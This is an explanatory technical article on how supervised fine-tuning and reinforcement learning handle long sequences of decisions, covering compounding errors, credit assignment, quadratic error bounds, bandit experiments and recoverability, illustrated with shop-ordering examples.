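# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for long sequences of decisions: compounding errors and credit assignment

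## Background: long tasks, demonstrations and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are two ways to train a neural network for tasks that take many decisions in a row. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers further train a pretrained model on recordings of an expert doing the task, so that the model becomes more likely to make the expert's decisions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and training increases the probability of the actions that led to higher scores. Developers use both to build agents that write code, search the web and operate other software over dozens or hundreds of steps.

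In a long task, an early decision changes the circumstances of every later one, a difficulty that single questions do not raise. A common argument is that copying an expert handles this badly and learning from rewards handles it better. The argument predates language models. It developed in work on vehicles, robots and games, as did most of its vocabulary.

### States, actions and total reward

Suppose an agent orders stock for a small shop each morning. Before ordering, it sees what is on the shelves, the money in the till, the deliveries under way and the day of the week. Together these make up the state, $s$. The order it places is the action, $a$. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that chooses an action from what the agent has seen so far, and is now usually a neural network. The probability that the agent places order $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi(a \mid s)$.

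Then the shop opens. Some of the milk sells, some spoils, and the day ends with a profit or a loss, which is the reward, $r$. The next morning's state depends partly on the order and partly on luck. If the agent runs the shop for 90 mornings, the horizon $H$ is 90, the number of dependent decisions in one run. The full record of the run, with its 90 states, 90 orders and 90 daily profits, is a trajectory. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure the quality of a policy by its expected total reward:

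$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big]$$

The superscript means that the average runs over the trajectories that $\pi$ itself produces, luck included.

A single action has a value too, and it is usually different from the reward that arrives the same day. The value $Q$ of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ is the total reward to expect from that step to the end, if the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

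$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \;\Big|\; s_h = s,\ a_h = a\Big]$$

Suppose it is the Thursday before a hot weekend and the freezer is half empty. If the agent skips the ice cream, the day's profit is 200 euros; if it orders, the profit is only 100. But a full freezer will bring in 700 euros over the remaining days, while a half-empty one will bring in 400. Ordering therefore has a value of 800 and skipping a value of 600, even though skipping earns more on Thursday. If the policy orders ice cream half the time in this state, the average value is 700. An action's advantage is its value minus this average, so ordering has an advantage of plus 100 and skipping has an advantage of minus 100.

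The phrase "and follows $\pi$ afterwards" matters because an action has a value only relative to the policy that makes the later decisions. For example, a large order of fresh fish has a high value if the agent marks down the leftovers the next day and a low one if it lets them rot.

### Where language models fit

An agent built on a language model fits the same scheme, with states and actions made of text. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent gets a household goal, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and issues commands such as "go to shelf 1" for up to 30 steps. The state is the history of observations and actions. The action is everything the model writes in one turn, including both its reasoning and the command at the end. Each turn also contains a smaller decision process, in which every token (a word or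 a piece of one) is an action and the state is the text up to that point.

The two levels differ in how the next state comes about. At the level of tokens there is no surprise: the new state is the old text with one token added. At the level of turns the environment answers, and the model cannot compute the answer in advance. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which deals with agents that repair software, writes the step between turns as

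$$s_{t+1} = s_t \circ a_t \circ o_t$$

where $o_t$ is the output of the tool that the agent called and $\circ$ joins pieces of text. The agent there receives a score only when the run is over. That is the usual arrangement for language-model agents, and it is harsher than the shop's, where some news arrives every evening.

The horizon $H$ of such a run depends on whether each turn or each token counts as a decision. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. $H$ is therefore about 64 if counted in turns and up to about 131,000 if counted in tokens. Any statement about how errors grow with $H$ needs a unit, but some are made without one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives run lengths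 in clock time for the training of a recent coding model. The median run took about 12 minutes, while roughly one in fifty took more than an hour and a few took more than six.

Calling the text so far "the state" is a slight simplification. The text may leave out things that affect the result, such as the contents of a file that the agent never opened. It may also leave out the agent's own earlier turns. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework in which the environment can summarize or drop earlier turns before it builds the next prompt, so the prompt on turn 50 may contain no trace of turn 3.

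### The two objectives

SFT needs an expert, but the mathematics does not require that expert to be the best possible one. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) notes that the expert can be a person, a rule of thumb or an exact optimization program. It can also be another model. Reflection AI produced its demonstrations with an earlier version of its own model and kept the runs that passed a filter for correctness and quality.

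Write $\pi^{E}$ for the expert's policy, $\theta$ for the weights of the network in training and $\tau$ for a trajectory. The two objectives are then

$$\textbf{SFT:}\quad \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi^{E}}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_h \mid s_h)\Big]$$

$$\textbf{RL:}\quad \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta}}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big]$$

SFT maximizes the log-probability of the expert's actions in the situations the expert encountered, while RL maximizes the expected total reward in the situations the policy itself reaches. SFT on demonstrations is a form of behavior cloning, an older term from robotics for learning a policy by predicting an expert's actions from recorded situations. When training language-model agents, developers mask out the tokens that the agent didn't write, so that the model doesn't also train on reproducing its tools' output. *ZGCM-1*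 (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes such a mask for SFT, and Cheng and colleagues use one for RL.

The SFT formula averages over situations in the demonstrations, while the RL formula averages over situations the agent itself reaches. An experienced shopkeeper rarely runs out of bread, so few of the recorded mornings begin with an empty bread shelf, and the trained agent's behavior on such mornings barely affects the SFT objective. Under RL, the mornings result from the agent's own orders, so an agent that keeps running out of bread gets plenty of training on empty shelves. RL training is slower, however, because the model has to generate new attempts and someone or something has to score them before each round of updates, whereas developers prepare SFT data once, in advance.

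The two objectives also differ in whether they include the consequences of actions. The SFT objective has no $r$. If the shopkeeper ordered 20 loaves, the objective depends only on the probability the model gives to 20 loaves, not on whether the rest of the probability is on 21 loaves or 2,000. Each recorded pair of situation and action is a separate training example, so the objective doesn't link Thursday's ice cream to Saturday's takings. The RL objective includes the takings but not what an experienced shopkeeper would have done.

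SFT can be written as a kind of RL, but both differences between them remain. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a single prompt $x$ with expert response $y$, the SFT update equals an RL update in which the model earns a reward of $1/\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)$ for reproducing the expert's response exactly and zero for anything else. The model earns this reward for matching the recording, whether or not the shop made money, and the factor $1/\pi_{\theta}$ cancels the averaging over the model's own outputs.

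Foster and colleagues give practical reasons for copying experts despite these drawbacks. For many tasks, it is easy to show the desired behavior but hard to write down a reward for it. In the shop example, a reward could easily count profit but not customers' goodwill. Copying also spares the learner from searching for good behavior by trial and error, and training tends to be more stable.

### One argument, two claims

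The argument against using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for long tasks usually combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that SFT produces fixed habits, and the second is that fixed habits fail when the task is long. A fixed habit here is a static heuristic that links a kind of situation to the expert's usual action without accounting for what the action leads to.

**The compounding claim is that a copy's errors compound.** Suppose the agent orders too little bread on Monday. Tuesday then begins with less bread on the shelf than in any of the recordings, so the network has less relevant training data and is more likely to make a mistake than it was on Monday. The difference between the situations in the training data and those the trained policy meets is called distribution shift. Compounding error is the loss that results when one mistake makes later ones more likely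 or more harmful, so that the total grows faster than linearly with the horizon $H$. In the classic worst-case analysis, it grows with the square of $H$. Jiang and colleagues state that SFT suffers from distribution shift, which can lead to compounding errors. Foster and colleagues ask how much of the problem is inherent in copying and how much comes from the way theorists had analyzed it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not perform credit assignment, which means working out how much each decision contributed to a later result. For example, the records of a profitable quarter might contain 90 orders, of which perhaps three made the difference. SFT raises the probability of all 90, with no extra weight on the three. For an agent whose only feedback is success or failure at the end, Zhang describes the problem as finding out which tokens, reasoning steps or tool calls were responsible for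 the outcome.

Either claim can hold without the other. A perfect copy of the shopkeeper would earn what the shopkeeper earns, on average, without any credit assignment, so the credit claim can be true without reducing earnings. Compounding requires only an imperfect copy and a task in which mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations that lower the reward. Labels on the three decisive orders would not by themselves prevent compounding. Switching to RL does not automatically solve credit assignment either. The RL objective contains only a total, and how much of that total is credited to an early decision depends on the training algorithm, most often some form of policy gradient. Zhang points out that widely used versions give every token in a run the same credit, whether it was right or wrong.

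### From a driving network to current agents

The worry about compounding errors dates from ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a modified Chevy van. The first version learned from 1,200 simulated road images, not from a human driver. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau warned that future training on real driving would need to include examples of returning to the road center after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), he described a version that learned from a person at the wheel in about five minutes. The person stayed in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no recoveries. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 additional views, as if the van had strayed, and used geometry to correct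 the steering direction for each. No comparably simple method gives the right next command for a half-repaired code repository.

The 1990 paper also gives an early example of a static heuristic. Pomerleau trained one network on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove the van well in that direction. On the way back, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from one side of the road to the other because the network had learned to rely on the ditch to decide where to steer.

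Developers of language-model agents now usually apply SFT first and RL second, and use them for different purposes. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training with small budgets, Verma (2026) uses SFT to teach form and RL against a program, such as a unit test, to teach judgment. Similarly, in *ZGCM-1*, SFT establishes the ways of responding and RL brings the gains in areas such as mathematics and code. Reflection AI kept the SFT phase for its agent short, using it to set the format of responses and tool calls and to introduce some reasoning behavior. The RL phase that followed lasted four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts.

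## Training on demonstrations: what the model learns and what the data leave out

Behavior cloning starts with recordings of an expert. For a language-model agent, each recording is one long text: the task, the expert's reasoning and first command, the tool's output, the next command, and so on until the run ends. The developer masks everything the expert didn't write. Training then goes through the text and, at each unmasked token, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that the expert actually wrote. *WebDancer* (2025), which describes an agent that searches the web, averages the result over the run:

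$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log \pi_{\theta}(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $M$ is the set of unmasked positions. The masked text still serves as input. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. An optimizer makes repeated small changes to the weights to lower the loss, usually going through all the recordings several times.

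A sufficiently flexible model reaches the lowest loss when its probabilities equal the expert's frequencies. For example, if the expert ordered 20 loaves on 70 percent of the mornings with the same model input, the model should give 20 loaves a probability of 0.7 for that input.

### Every token counts the same

The formula gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. An agent that repairs software might write 300 tokens of explanation and then a 12-token command in which one token determines whether it edits the right file. That token gets only 1/312 of the weight.

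Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, criticized methods that ask the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached. These methods go further than plain cloning, but they still count every disagreement with the expert equally. In the paper's example of a car near the edge of a cliff, driving off can look like a good policy, because the expert just goes straight from then on and is easy to copy. An imperfect learner will make some mistakes, and a score based only on agreement gives it no reason to prefer the less harmful ones.

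Developers can manually change how much each step counts in the loss. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a method for training agents on written critiques, gives a weight of 1 to turns the agent got wrong and 0.1 to turns it got right. In *ATLaS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) computed the loss on at most 30 percent of the expert's steps. They asked GPT-4o to read each run and pick the critical steps, such as forming a plan or correcting an earlier mistake. The other steps stayed in the input. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 65.9 on ten kinds of task from the training data, compared with 60.5 for the same model trained on every step. It averaged 38.4 on four kinds of task that weren't in the training data, compared with 36.2.

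They also tried training on the 30 percent of steps that the untrained model found hardest to predict, which did worse than training on everything, with averages of 53.2 and 22.1. A step can be hard to predict because it matters or because the expert has an odd way of doing things, and the loss is high in both cases. GPT-4o's labels are only guesses from reading about which steps mattered, since nobody reran the tasks with those steps changed, but using them still seems to have helped.

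### The actions the expert did not take

Reweighting can't supply information that the recordings lack. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that an agent learning to book flights from an expert sees only successful bookings, never the error message that follows a badly filled form. The paper proposes letting the agent try other actions at points along the expert's run and training it on what happens next, without any reward.

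Training on demonstrations also discourages some actions that would have been fine. *CARL* (2026), a study of planning with language models, notes that a planning problem may have many valid solutions, while the data usually contain only one, often without the reasoning that led to it. Log loss treats an equally good alternative plan the same as a disastrous one, because probability given to either is taken from the recorded answer.

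In the shop example, the recordings show the value of at most one action per morning, which isn't enough to calculate an advantage.

### An order before a holiday

In a simple example, a shop sells drinks by the case. Its expert orders 10 cases on 95 mornings and 30 cases on the 5 mornings before a holiday, which always matches demand. Each missing case costs the shop $40, because disappointed customers go elsewhere over the following weeks, and each spare case costs $1.

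A copy trained without the calendar in its input can't tell a holiday from any other day. It matches the expert most often by ordering 10 cases every morning, which is right 95 times out of 100. But the shop is then 20 cases short on each of the 5 holidays, and those 100 missing cases add up to a loss of $4,000 compared with the expert. The policy with the lowest log loss orders 10 cases with probability 0.95 and 30 with probability 0.05. Sampling from it hardly helps, since the average loss is still $3,895.

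Suppose the developer instead picks the standing order that earns the most, with the calendar still missing. Each case added to the order wastes $1 on each of the 95 ordinary mornings and saves $40 on each of the 5 holidays, so it costs $95 and brings in $200. Adding cases is therefore worthwhile until the order reaches 30. A shop that always orders 30 agrees with the expert on only 5 mornings, but it loses $1,900 on 1,900 spare cases, less than half as much as the copy loses.

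The match rate is therefore a poor measure of how much money a copy's mistakes lose. Another copy might recognize every holiday but order 30 by mistake on 5 ordinary mornings. It would also match the expert 95 times out of 100, but it would lose $100 rather than $4,000.

Choosing by reward works only if the reward includes the customers lost weeks later. If it covers only the same day's accounts, a spare case counts as a cost but a missing case doesn't, so always ordering 10 looks best again.

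A copy that can see the calendar orders 30 before holidays because the expert did, and it needs no information about the $40. The expert has already worked out which orders matter, and a perfect copy inherits the result. An imperfect copy inherits only part of it, and nothing in its training separates the cheap errors from the expensive ones. (Theorists call a learner misspecified if it can't represent the expert's policy, and prove separate results for that case.)

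### When the expert has already looked ahead

In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) give the most direct evidence that a model trained on demonstrations can learn to act with foresight. In their main task, an agent with ten possible energy levels chooses between charging and working. Charging carries a small immediate penalty, and working earns more reward at a higher energy level, so the agent has to give up reward early to get more later. They completed all the credit assignment before training by computing the best policy with backward induction, which finds the best last action for every state, then the best second-to-last action given that, and so on back to the start.

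They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on runs of this policy in 3,200 versions of the task and measured the share of the optimal reward that the model failed to earn. With two example runs in the prompt but no fine-tuning, the model missed 15.9 percent at a horizon of 5, 31.1 percent at 10 and 43.2 percent at 15. Fine-tuning cut these to 3, 15 and 15 percent. The gain in percentage points was largest at the longest horizon, which suggests that copying can help on long tasks.

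Proportionally, though, fine-tuning reduced the loss most at the shortest horizon, and the remaining loss was five times larger at 10 steps than at 5. A horizon of 15 steps is also short compared with the 64 turns of a typical software repair. The study has no RL-trained model for comparison. It also needs an expert that can compute the optimal action, which the authors list as a limitation because such an expert is hard to build for complex problems.

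### Testing for a static heuristic

In familiar situations, an agent that follows a fixed habit acts the same way as one that considers consequences. To tell them apart, a test has to change what an action leads to while keeping the rest of the situation familiar. For example, we could tell the agent without a calendar that a spare case now costs $50. Always ordering 30 would then lose $95,000, while always ordering 10 would still lose $4,000. An agent that considers consequences should switch to 10.

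The agent chosen by reward might well fail this test. "Always order 30" is as fixed a rule as "always order 10", although it suits the old costs. Neither training method guarantees that a policy will use or avoid a static heuristic, so it makes sense to check the trained policy for one.

Bandit tasks are an easy-to-run version of the test. In a bandit task, the agent faces several buttons with unknown average payoffs and presses one at a time. The best button differs from one run to the next, so a good agent has to try the buttons before settling on one. Under a standard rule called upper confidence bound (UCB), the agent scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the agent has pressed it, then presses the button with the highest score.

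Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave such tasks to Google's Gemma2 models. With 10 buttons and 50 presses, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 65 percent of the buttons, even when they reasoned before each press. They settled early on the best button they had seen. When the researchers filled the 2-billion-parameter model's history with repetitions of one button, it pressed that button 96 percent of the time, whether or not the button gave a high reward.

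They also asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the totals and act on them. It calculated correctly 87 percent of the time. When it did, it still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried more often (58 percent) than the button its calculation favored (21 percent). They call this failure to act on a correct calculation the knowing-doing gap.

Nobody had fine-tuned these general-purpose models on bandit demonstrations. Schmied and colleagues suspect that supervised pretraining causes the tendency to repeat actions, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. RL reduced this tendency. After few repetitions, the 2-billion-parameter model's share of presses on the most frequent button fell from 70 to 35 percent, though the model still explored less than it should. SFT on 32,000 runs of UCB did better, bringing the model's losses close to those of UCB itself,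 with or without written reasoning in the data.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared the two methods more closely. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on runs of 50 presses with five buttons and tested them on 64 runs of 300 presses. The SFT data showed UCB's arithmetic at every step. The three RL versions used different rewards: the actual payoff, a less noisy reward based on each button's true average, and a reward of 1 for choosing the same button as UCB. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model on the kind of task it trained on.

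| Policy | Presses on the best button | Runs (of 64) that abandoned the best button by press 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0 |
| SFT on UCB's calculations | 81.3% | 4 |
| RL on actual payoffs | 79.8% | 1 |
| RL on true averages | 81.1% | 2 |
| RL on agreement with UCB | 85.7% | 5 |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 2 |
| Always the best average so far | 71.7% | 16 |

Every kind of training made the model better on average but also more likely to permanently abandon the best button. The counts in the last column are too small to rank the methods, but they don't support the idea that only copying leads to early commitment. The model rewarded for matching UCB learned its own formula, in which the bonus for a neglected button stops growing. It could therefore abandon a button permanently after a few bad results, which UCB's growing bonus is meant to prevent.

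The SFT model learned a procedure, but carried it out reliably only near the training data. A version trained on bell-curve payoffs kept following UCB's choices on every other kind of task in the study. A version trained only on payoffs of 0 and 1 made systematic errors in simple arithmetic when it met negative payoffs, and then often did not use its own results. The SFT model's calculation errors also jumped at press 51, the first beyond the length of the training runs.

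RL also had weaknesses. The models trained on payoffs or true averages varied more in their worst results on unfamiliar tasks. A 3-billion-parameter model improved with either form of instruction from UCB, but not when it trained on true averages. This may be because small models have trouble assigning credit over many steps, and an expert can do it for them.

### Planning on a map

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical case for RL in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of points. The SFT data are random valid paths, so the "expert" does not prefer good routes.

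They assume that the model chooses its next point based only on the current point and the target, and their experiments with a one-layer network roughly support this. Under that assumption, they prove that the best SFT solution reproduces the frequencies in the data. If 60 percent of the recorded paths that passed through A on the way to Z went next to B, the model goes to B with probability 0.6. If no recorded path passed through A on the way to Z, the loss does not constrain the model's choice. Even if the data contain a path from A to B and another from B to Z, SFT does not train the model to join them.

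Their second theorem shows that the policy-gradient loss is identical to the SFT loss on the correct paths the model has just generated, provided that the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise and that no extra term holds the model near its starting point. In this setting, RL's advantage comes entirely from the data, because the model keeps generating new paths, some of which are correct and absent from the original set. In their main experiment, more SFT on the old paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs of points, while policy gradient raised it. But policy gradient also reduced the variety of paths until the model produced only one per pair, and accuracy on new pairs then began to fall.

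The same paper applies the analysis to Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which the agent rearranges stacked blocks. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, and the SFT data contained 50,000 paths between them. SFT left some of the rarer moves with low weights in the network, and both policy gradient and Q-learning (an RL method that estimates the values of actions) recovered more of them. The experiment measured which moves the network had stored. The training data included every pair of arrangements, and the paper doesn't compare how often the models solved the puzzles. The result fits the theorem about frequencies but is weak evidence that RL-trained language models plan better.

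### Keeping only the successes

Developers often filter demonstrations before training, as Reflection AI did for its coding agent. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this brings SFT closer to RL. Let a reference policy produce the recorded runs, with $R(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. Write $p_{\theta}(\tau)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ for the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy produce that run. The trained policy's success rate is then an average over the recorded runs, each weighted by a ratio:

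$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim \text{ref}}\Big[\frac{p_{\theta}(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\Big]$$

This requires that the reference policy could have produced any run that the trained policy can. For every positive number $x$, it is true that $x \geq 1 + \log x$. Putting the ratio in place of $x$ gives

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; c\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in D^{+}}\big[\log p_{\theta}(\tau)\big] + C$$

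where $D^{+}$ is the set of successful runs, $c$ is the share of runs that succeeded and $C$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. The average on the right is the SFT objective on the successful runs. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a floor under the success rate.

Filtering also does some credit assignment, by treating every step of a successful run as good and dropping every step of a failed one. This is crude for any single run, because when a run succeeds by luck, its mistakes stay in the training data. Over many runs, however, actions that help appear more often among the successes.

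The lower bound equals the true success rate when the two policies are identical and drops further below it as they diverge. Suppose training makes each action in a successful 64-step run 5 percent more probable. The ratio $x$ for the whole run is then about 23, while $1 + \log x$ is only about 4. The bound loosens quickly over long runs because the ratios for each step are multiplied together. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by giving more weight to runs that have become more probable under the current policy, with limits that keep the weights from growing too large. Their version beat ordinary SFT on the same data and solved 66.7 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

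A higher floor doesn't necessarily lead to the best policy. In the drinks shop, the expert's runs all succeed, so a filter removes nothing and the copy without a calendar goes on ordering 10. If the developer instead let the copy run the shop and trained it on only the cheapest runs, orders of 30 would be slightly more common in those runs than in the full set. This is because an order of 30 saves $800 before a holiday and wastes only $20 on any other morning. Repeating the procedure many times would move the copy toward always ordering 30, provided it sometimes orders 30 to begin with. The procedure is close to the policy gradient in the theorem by Wang and colleagues.

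## Estimating the damage: how small errors can grow with the length of a task

The drinks shop started afresh every morning, so a bad order cost money but didn't make the next order any harder to get right. In most long tasks, a mistake carries over to later decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss from copying in such tasks has an upper bound that grows with the square of the horizon.

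### The quadratic bound

Assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, so any other action counts as a mistake. Also assume that the copy can lose at most 1 per step compared with the expert. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the copy makes a mistake at step $t$ when it faces a situation from the expert's runs, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over all $H$ steps. A developer can estimate $e$ by testing the copy on recordings kept out of training.

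Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a university lecture, goes through the proof line by line. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows.

1. Let the copy and the expert start in the same situation and have the same luck. Their runs are identical until the copy's first mistake, so up to that point the copy faces only the expert's situations. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $i$ is therefore at most $e_i$.
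2. The probability that the copy has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$. If the error rate is constant, this is $te$.
3. A copy that has made no mistake by step $t$ loses nothing at that step, and a copy that has made one loses at most 1. The expected loss at step $t$ is therefore also at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$.
4. Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\pi) \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i \;\leq\; H\sum_{i=1}^{H} e_i \;=\; eH^2$$

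With a constant error rate, the double sum is $eH(H+1)/2$, or about half of the final figure.

The third step is pessimistic because it assumes the worst about everything after the copy's first mistake. This assumption is necessary because $e$ measures error only in the expert's situations, and a copy with a tiny $e$ can behave arbitrarily badly anywhere else. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple model that learned to steer a car in a video game. Its error on new images from the expert's driving was close to its training error, yet it quickly drove off the road.

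SFT lowers log loss, not the rate of mistakes, but a similar bound holds. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, measure the copy's error by $\varepsilon$, the amount by which its log loss exceeds the lowest possible value. In their setting the task never ends, but each step counts for less than the one before by a factor $\gamma$, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the loss is at most

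$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

This bound is again quadratic in the horizon. Because it scales with the square root of the excess log loss, training has to cut that loss to a quarter to halve the bound.

### A task that reaches the bound

An upper bound can be far above any damage that actually occurs. Ross and Bagnell therefore gave an example with three states, here called A, B and C. The expert starts in A, moves to B and stays there for the rest of the run. A wrong action in A leads to C, which the expert never visits.

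Suppose the copy takes the wrong action in A with probability $eH$ and always acts correctly in B. In C it always acts wrongly and stays there, because no recording shows what to do there. The expert is in A for only one of its $H$ steps, so the copy's error rate on the expert's situations is $eH \times 1/H = e$. But when the copy runs by itself, it goes to C with probability $eH$ and then gets all $H$ steps wrong. Its expected loss is therefore $eH \times H = eH^2$, which equals the bound.

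With a horizon of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, $eH$ equals 1. This copy agrees with the expert on 99 percent of recorded steps but gets every step wrong when it acts alone.

The example proves that a low error rate can't guarantee a low loss, but not that training would produce such a copy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that behavior cloning loses nothing on this task after a single demonstration, because one run shows the right actions in A and B. They then constructed harder tasks on which every learner does badly. With $N$ demonstrations and $|S|$ possible states, the loss is at least of order $|S|H^2/N$, even for a learner that can ask the expert questions as it goes. More data still helps, since the loss falls as $1/N$.

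### What an error rate of 1 percent costs

The damage depends heavily on what happens after a mistake. The table shows the expected number of lost steps for a copy that makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each step while it is on track.

| After a mistake | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that step is lost | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each later step has a 20% chance of getting back on track | 0.3 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
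| Each later step has a 1% chance of getting back on track | 0.5 | 29 | 76 |
| Every later step is lost | 0.5 | 37 | 114 |

The last row follows from a sum that Rajaraman and colleagues use to explain the bound informally. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$ and then costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1)$$

The row with a 1 percent chance of getting back comes from an example by the computer scientist Matti Kääriäinen, which Sokolov works through. A program labels a sequence of items that all have the same correct label. It bases each label on the previous one, which it repeats 99 percent of the time. After one slip, every label is wrong until another slip returns the program to the correct one.

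Losses in the last row grow about 70-fold between 10 and 100 steps, but only threefold between 100 and 200. By step 200, 87 percent of runs have gone wrong, and the loss in a run can't exceed its number of steps. Growth is close to quadratic only while the horizon is short compared with $1/e$, which is 100 steps here. For much longer tasks, the copy loses most of the steps in every run. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore write the bound as the smaller of $H$ and $eH^2$.

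At 10 steps, the worst case in the table loses less than half a step more than the best case. A developer who tests only on short tasks could easily miss the difference between a copy that recovers from its mistakes and one that never does.

### Three effects that look alike

An agent can do worse on longer tasks for at least three reasons, though people often describe them all as compounding errors. Training with rewards helps with some of these causes more than others.

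In **distribution shift**, one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, and those lead to more mistakes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from a human driver. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while, so the previous action predicts the next one very well, and the car learns to rely on it. If the car then brakes by mistake, it brakes again because it has just braked. Language-model agents usually have their own earlier turns in the prompt, so they can get stuck in the same way.

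RL can remedy this because it trains the policy in the situations that the policy's own actions produce. A method called DAgger does the same without rewards, by having an expert label those situations with the right actions.

**All-or-nothing scoring.** Suppose a task of $H$ steps counts as a success only if every step is right, and the policy gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then succeeds with probability $p^H$, which is 0.37 for $p = 0.99$ and 100 steps. This calculation assumes no distribution shift, so the policy is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. With equal partial credit for each correct step, the same policy would score 99 percent on average.

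This affects every imperfect policy, whatever the training method. Both RL and better demonstrations can help by raising $p$. To succeed 90 percent of the time over 100 steps, the policy needs an error rate of about 0.1 percent per step. Alternatively, developers can keep a single error from ruining the whole task, for example by teaching the agent to check its work and fix its mistakes.

An agent can also become less reliable as a run goes on. If its error rate climbs steadily from 1 percent to 3 percent over 100 steps, its chance of a run without errors is about 0.13, compared with 0.37 at a constant 1 percent. The cause may be distribution shift, but the last steps of the task may also be the hardest, or the agent may handle long texts worse than short ones. Length is probably why the bandit model started to miscalculate at press 51, just past the length of its training runs.

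RL can counter a rise in the error rate that comes from the agent's own earlier mistakes. If the agent has never trained on runs that long, longer demonstrations might work just as well. A falling success rate doesn't show which of the three effects is responsible, so a developer needs error rates for individual steps to tell them apart.

### Recoverability

A mistake does little damage if a competent agent could correct it. If the bread shop's owner orders too few loaves, the shop loses a day's sales, but an experienced shopkeeper who takes over the next morning can restock. Letting the shop's lease run out may lose the sales of every remaining day. Similarly, a coding agent that edits the wrong file can undo the edit in a turn or two, but if it deletes the only copy of a database, even a highly skilled agent can't recover it.

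Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put this into a number, $u$. In terms of rewards, $u$ is a limit on how much value one wrong action can destroy if the expert makes every later decision:

$$Q_t^{\pi^{E}}(s,\pi^{E}(s)) - Q_t^{\pi^{E}}(s,a) \;\leq\; u$$

The limit must hold for every action $a$, at every step $t$, in every state $s$ that the copy can reach. A small $u$ means the task is recoverable. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly more general definition of $u$, because the learner doesn't know the true reward. It describes $u$ as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

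If the harm from a mistake shrinks by 20 percent at every step after the expert takes over, the total harm $u$ is at most $1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = 5$, no matter how long the task is. If a mistake ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $H$.

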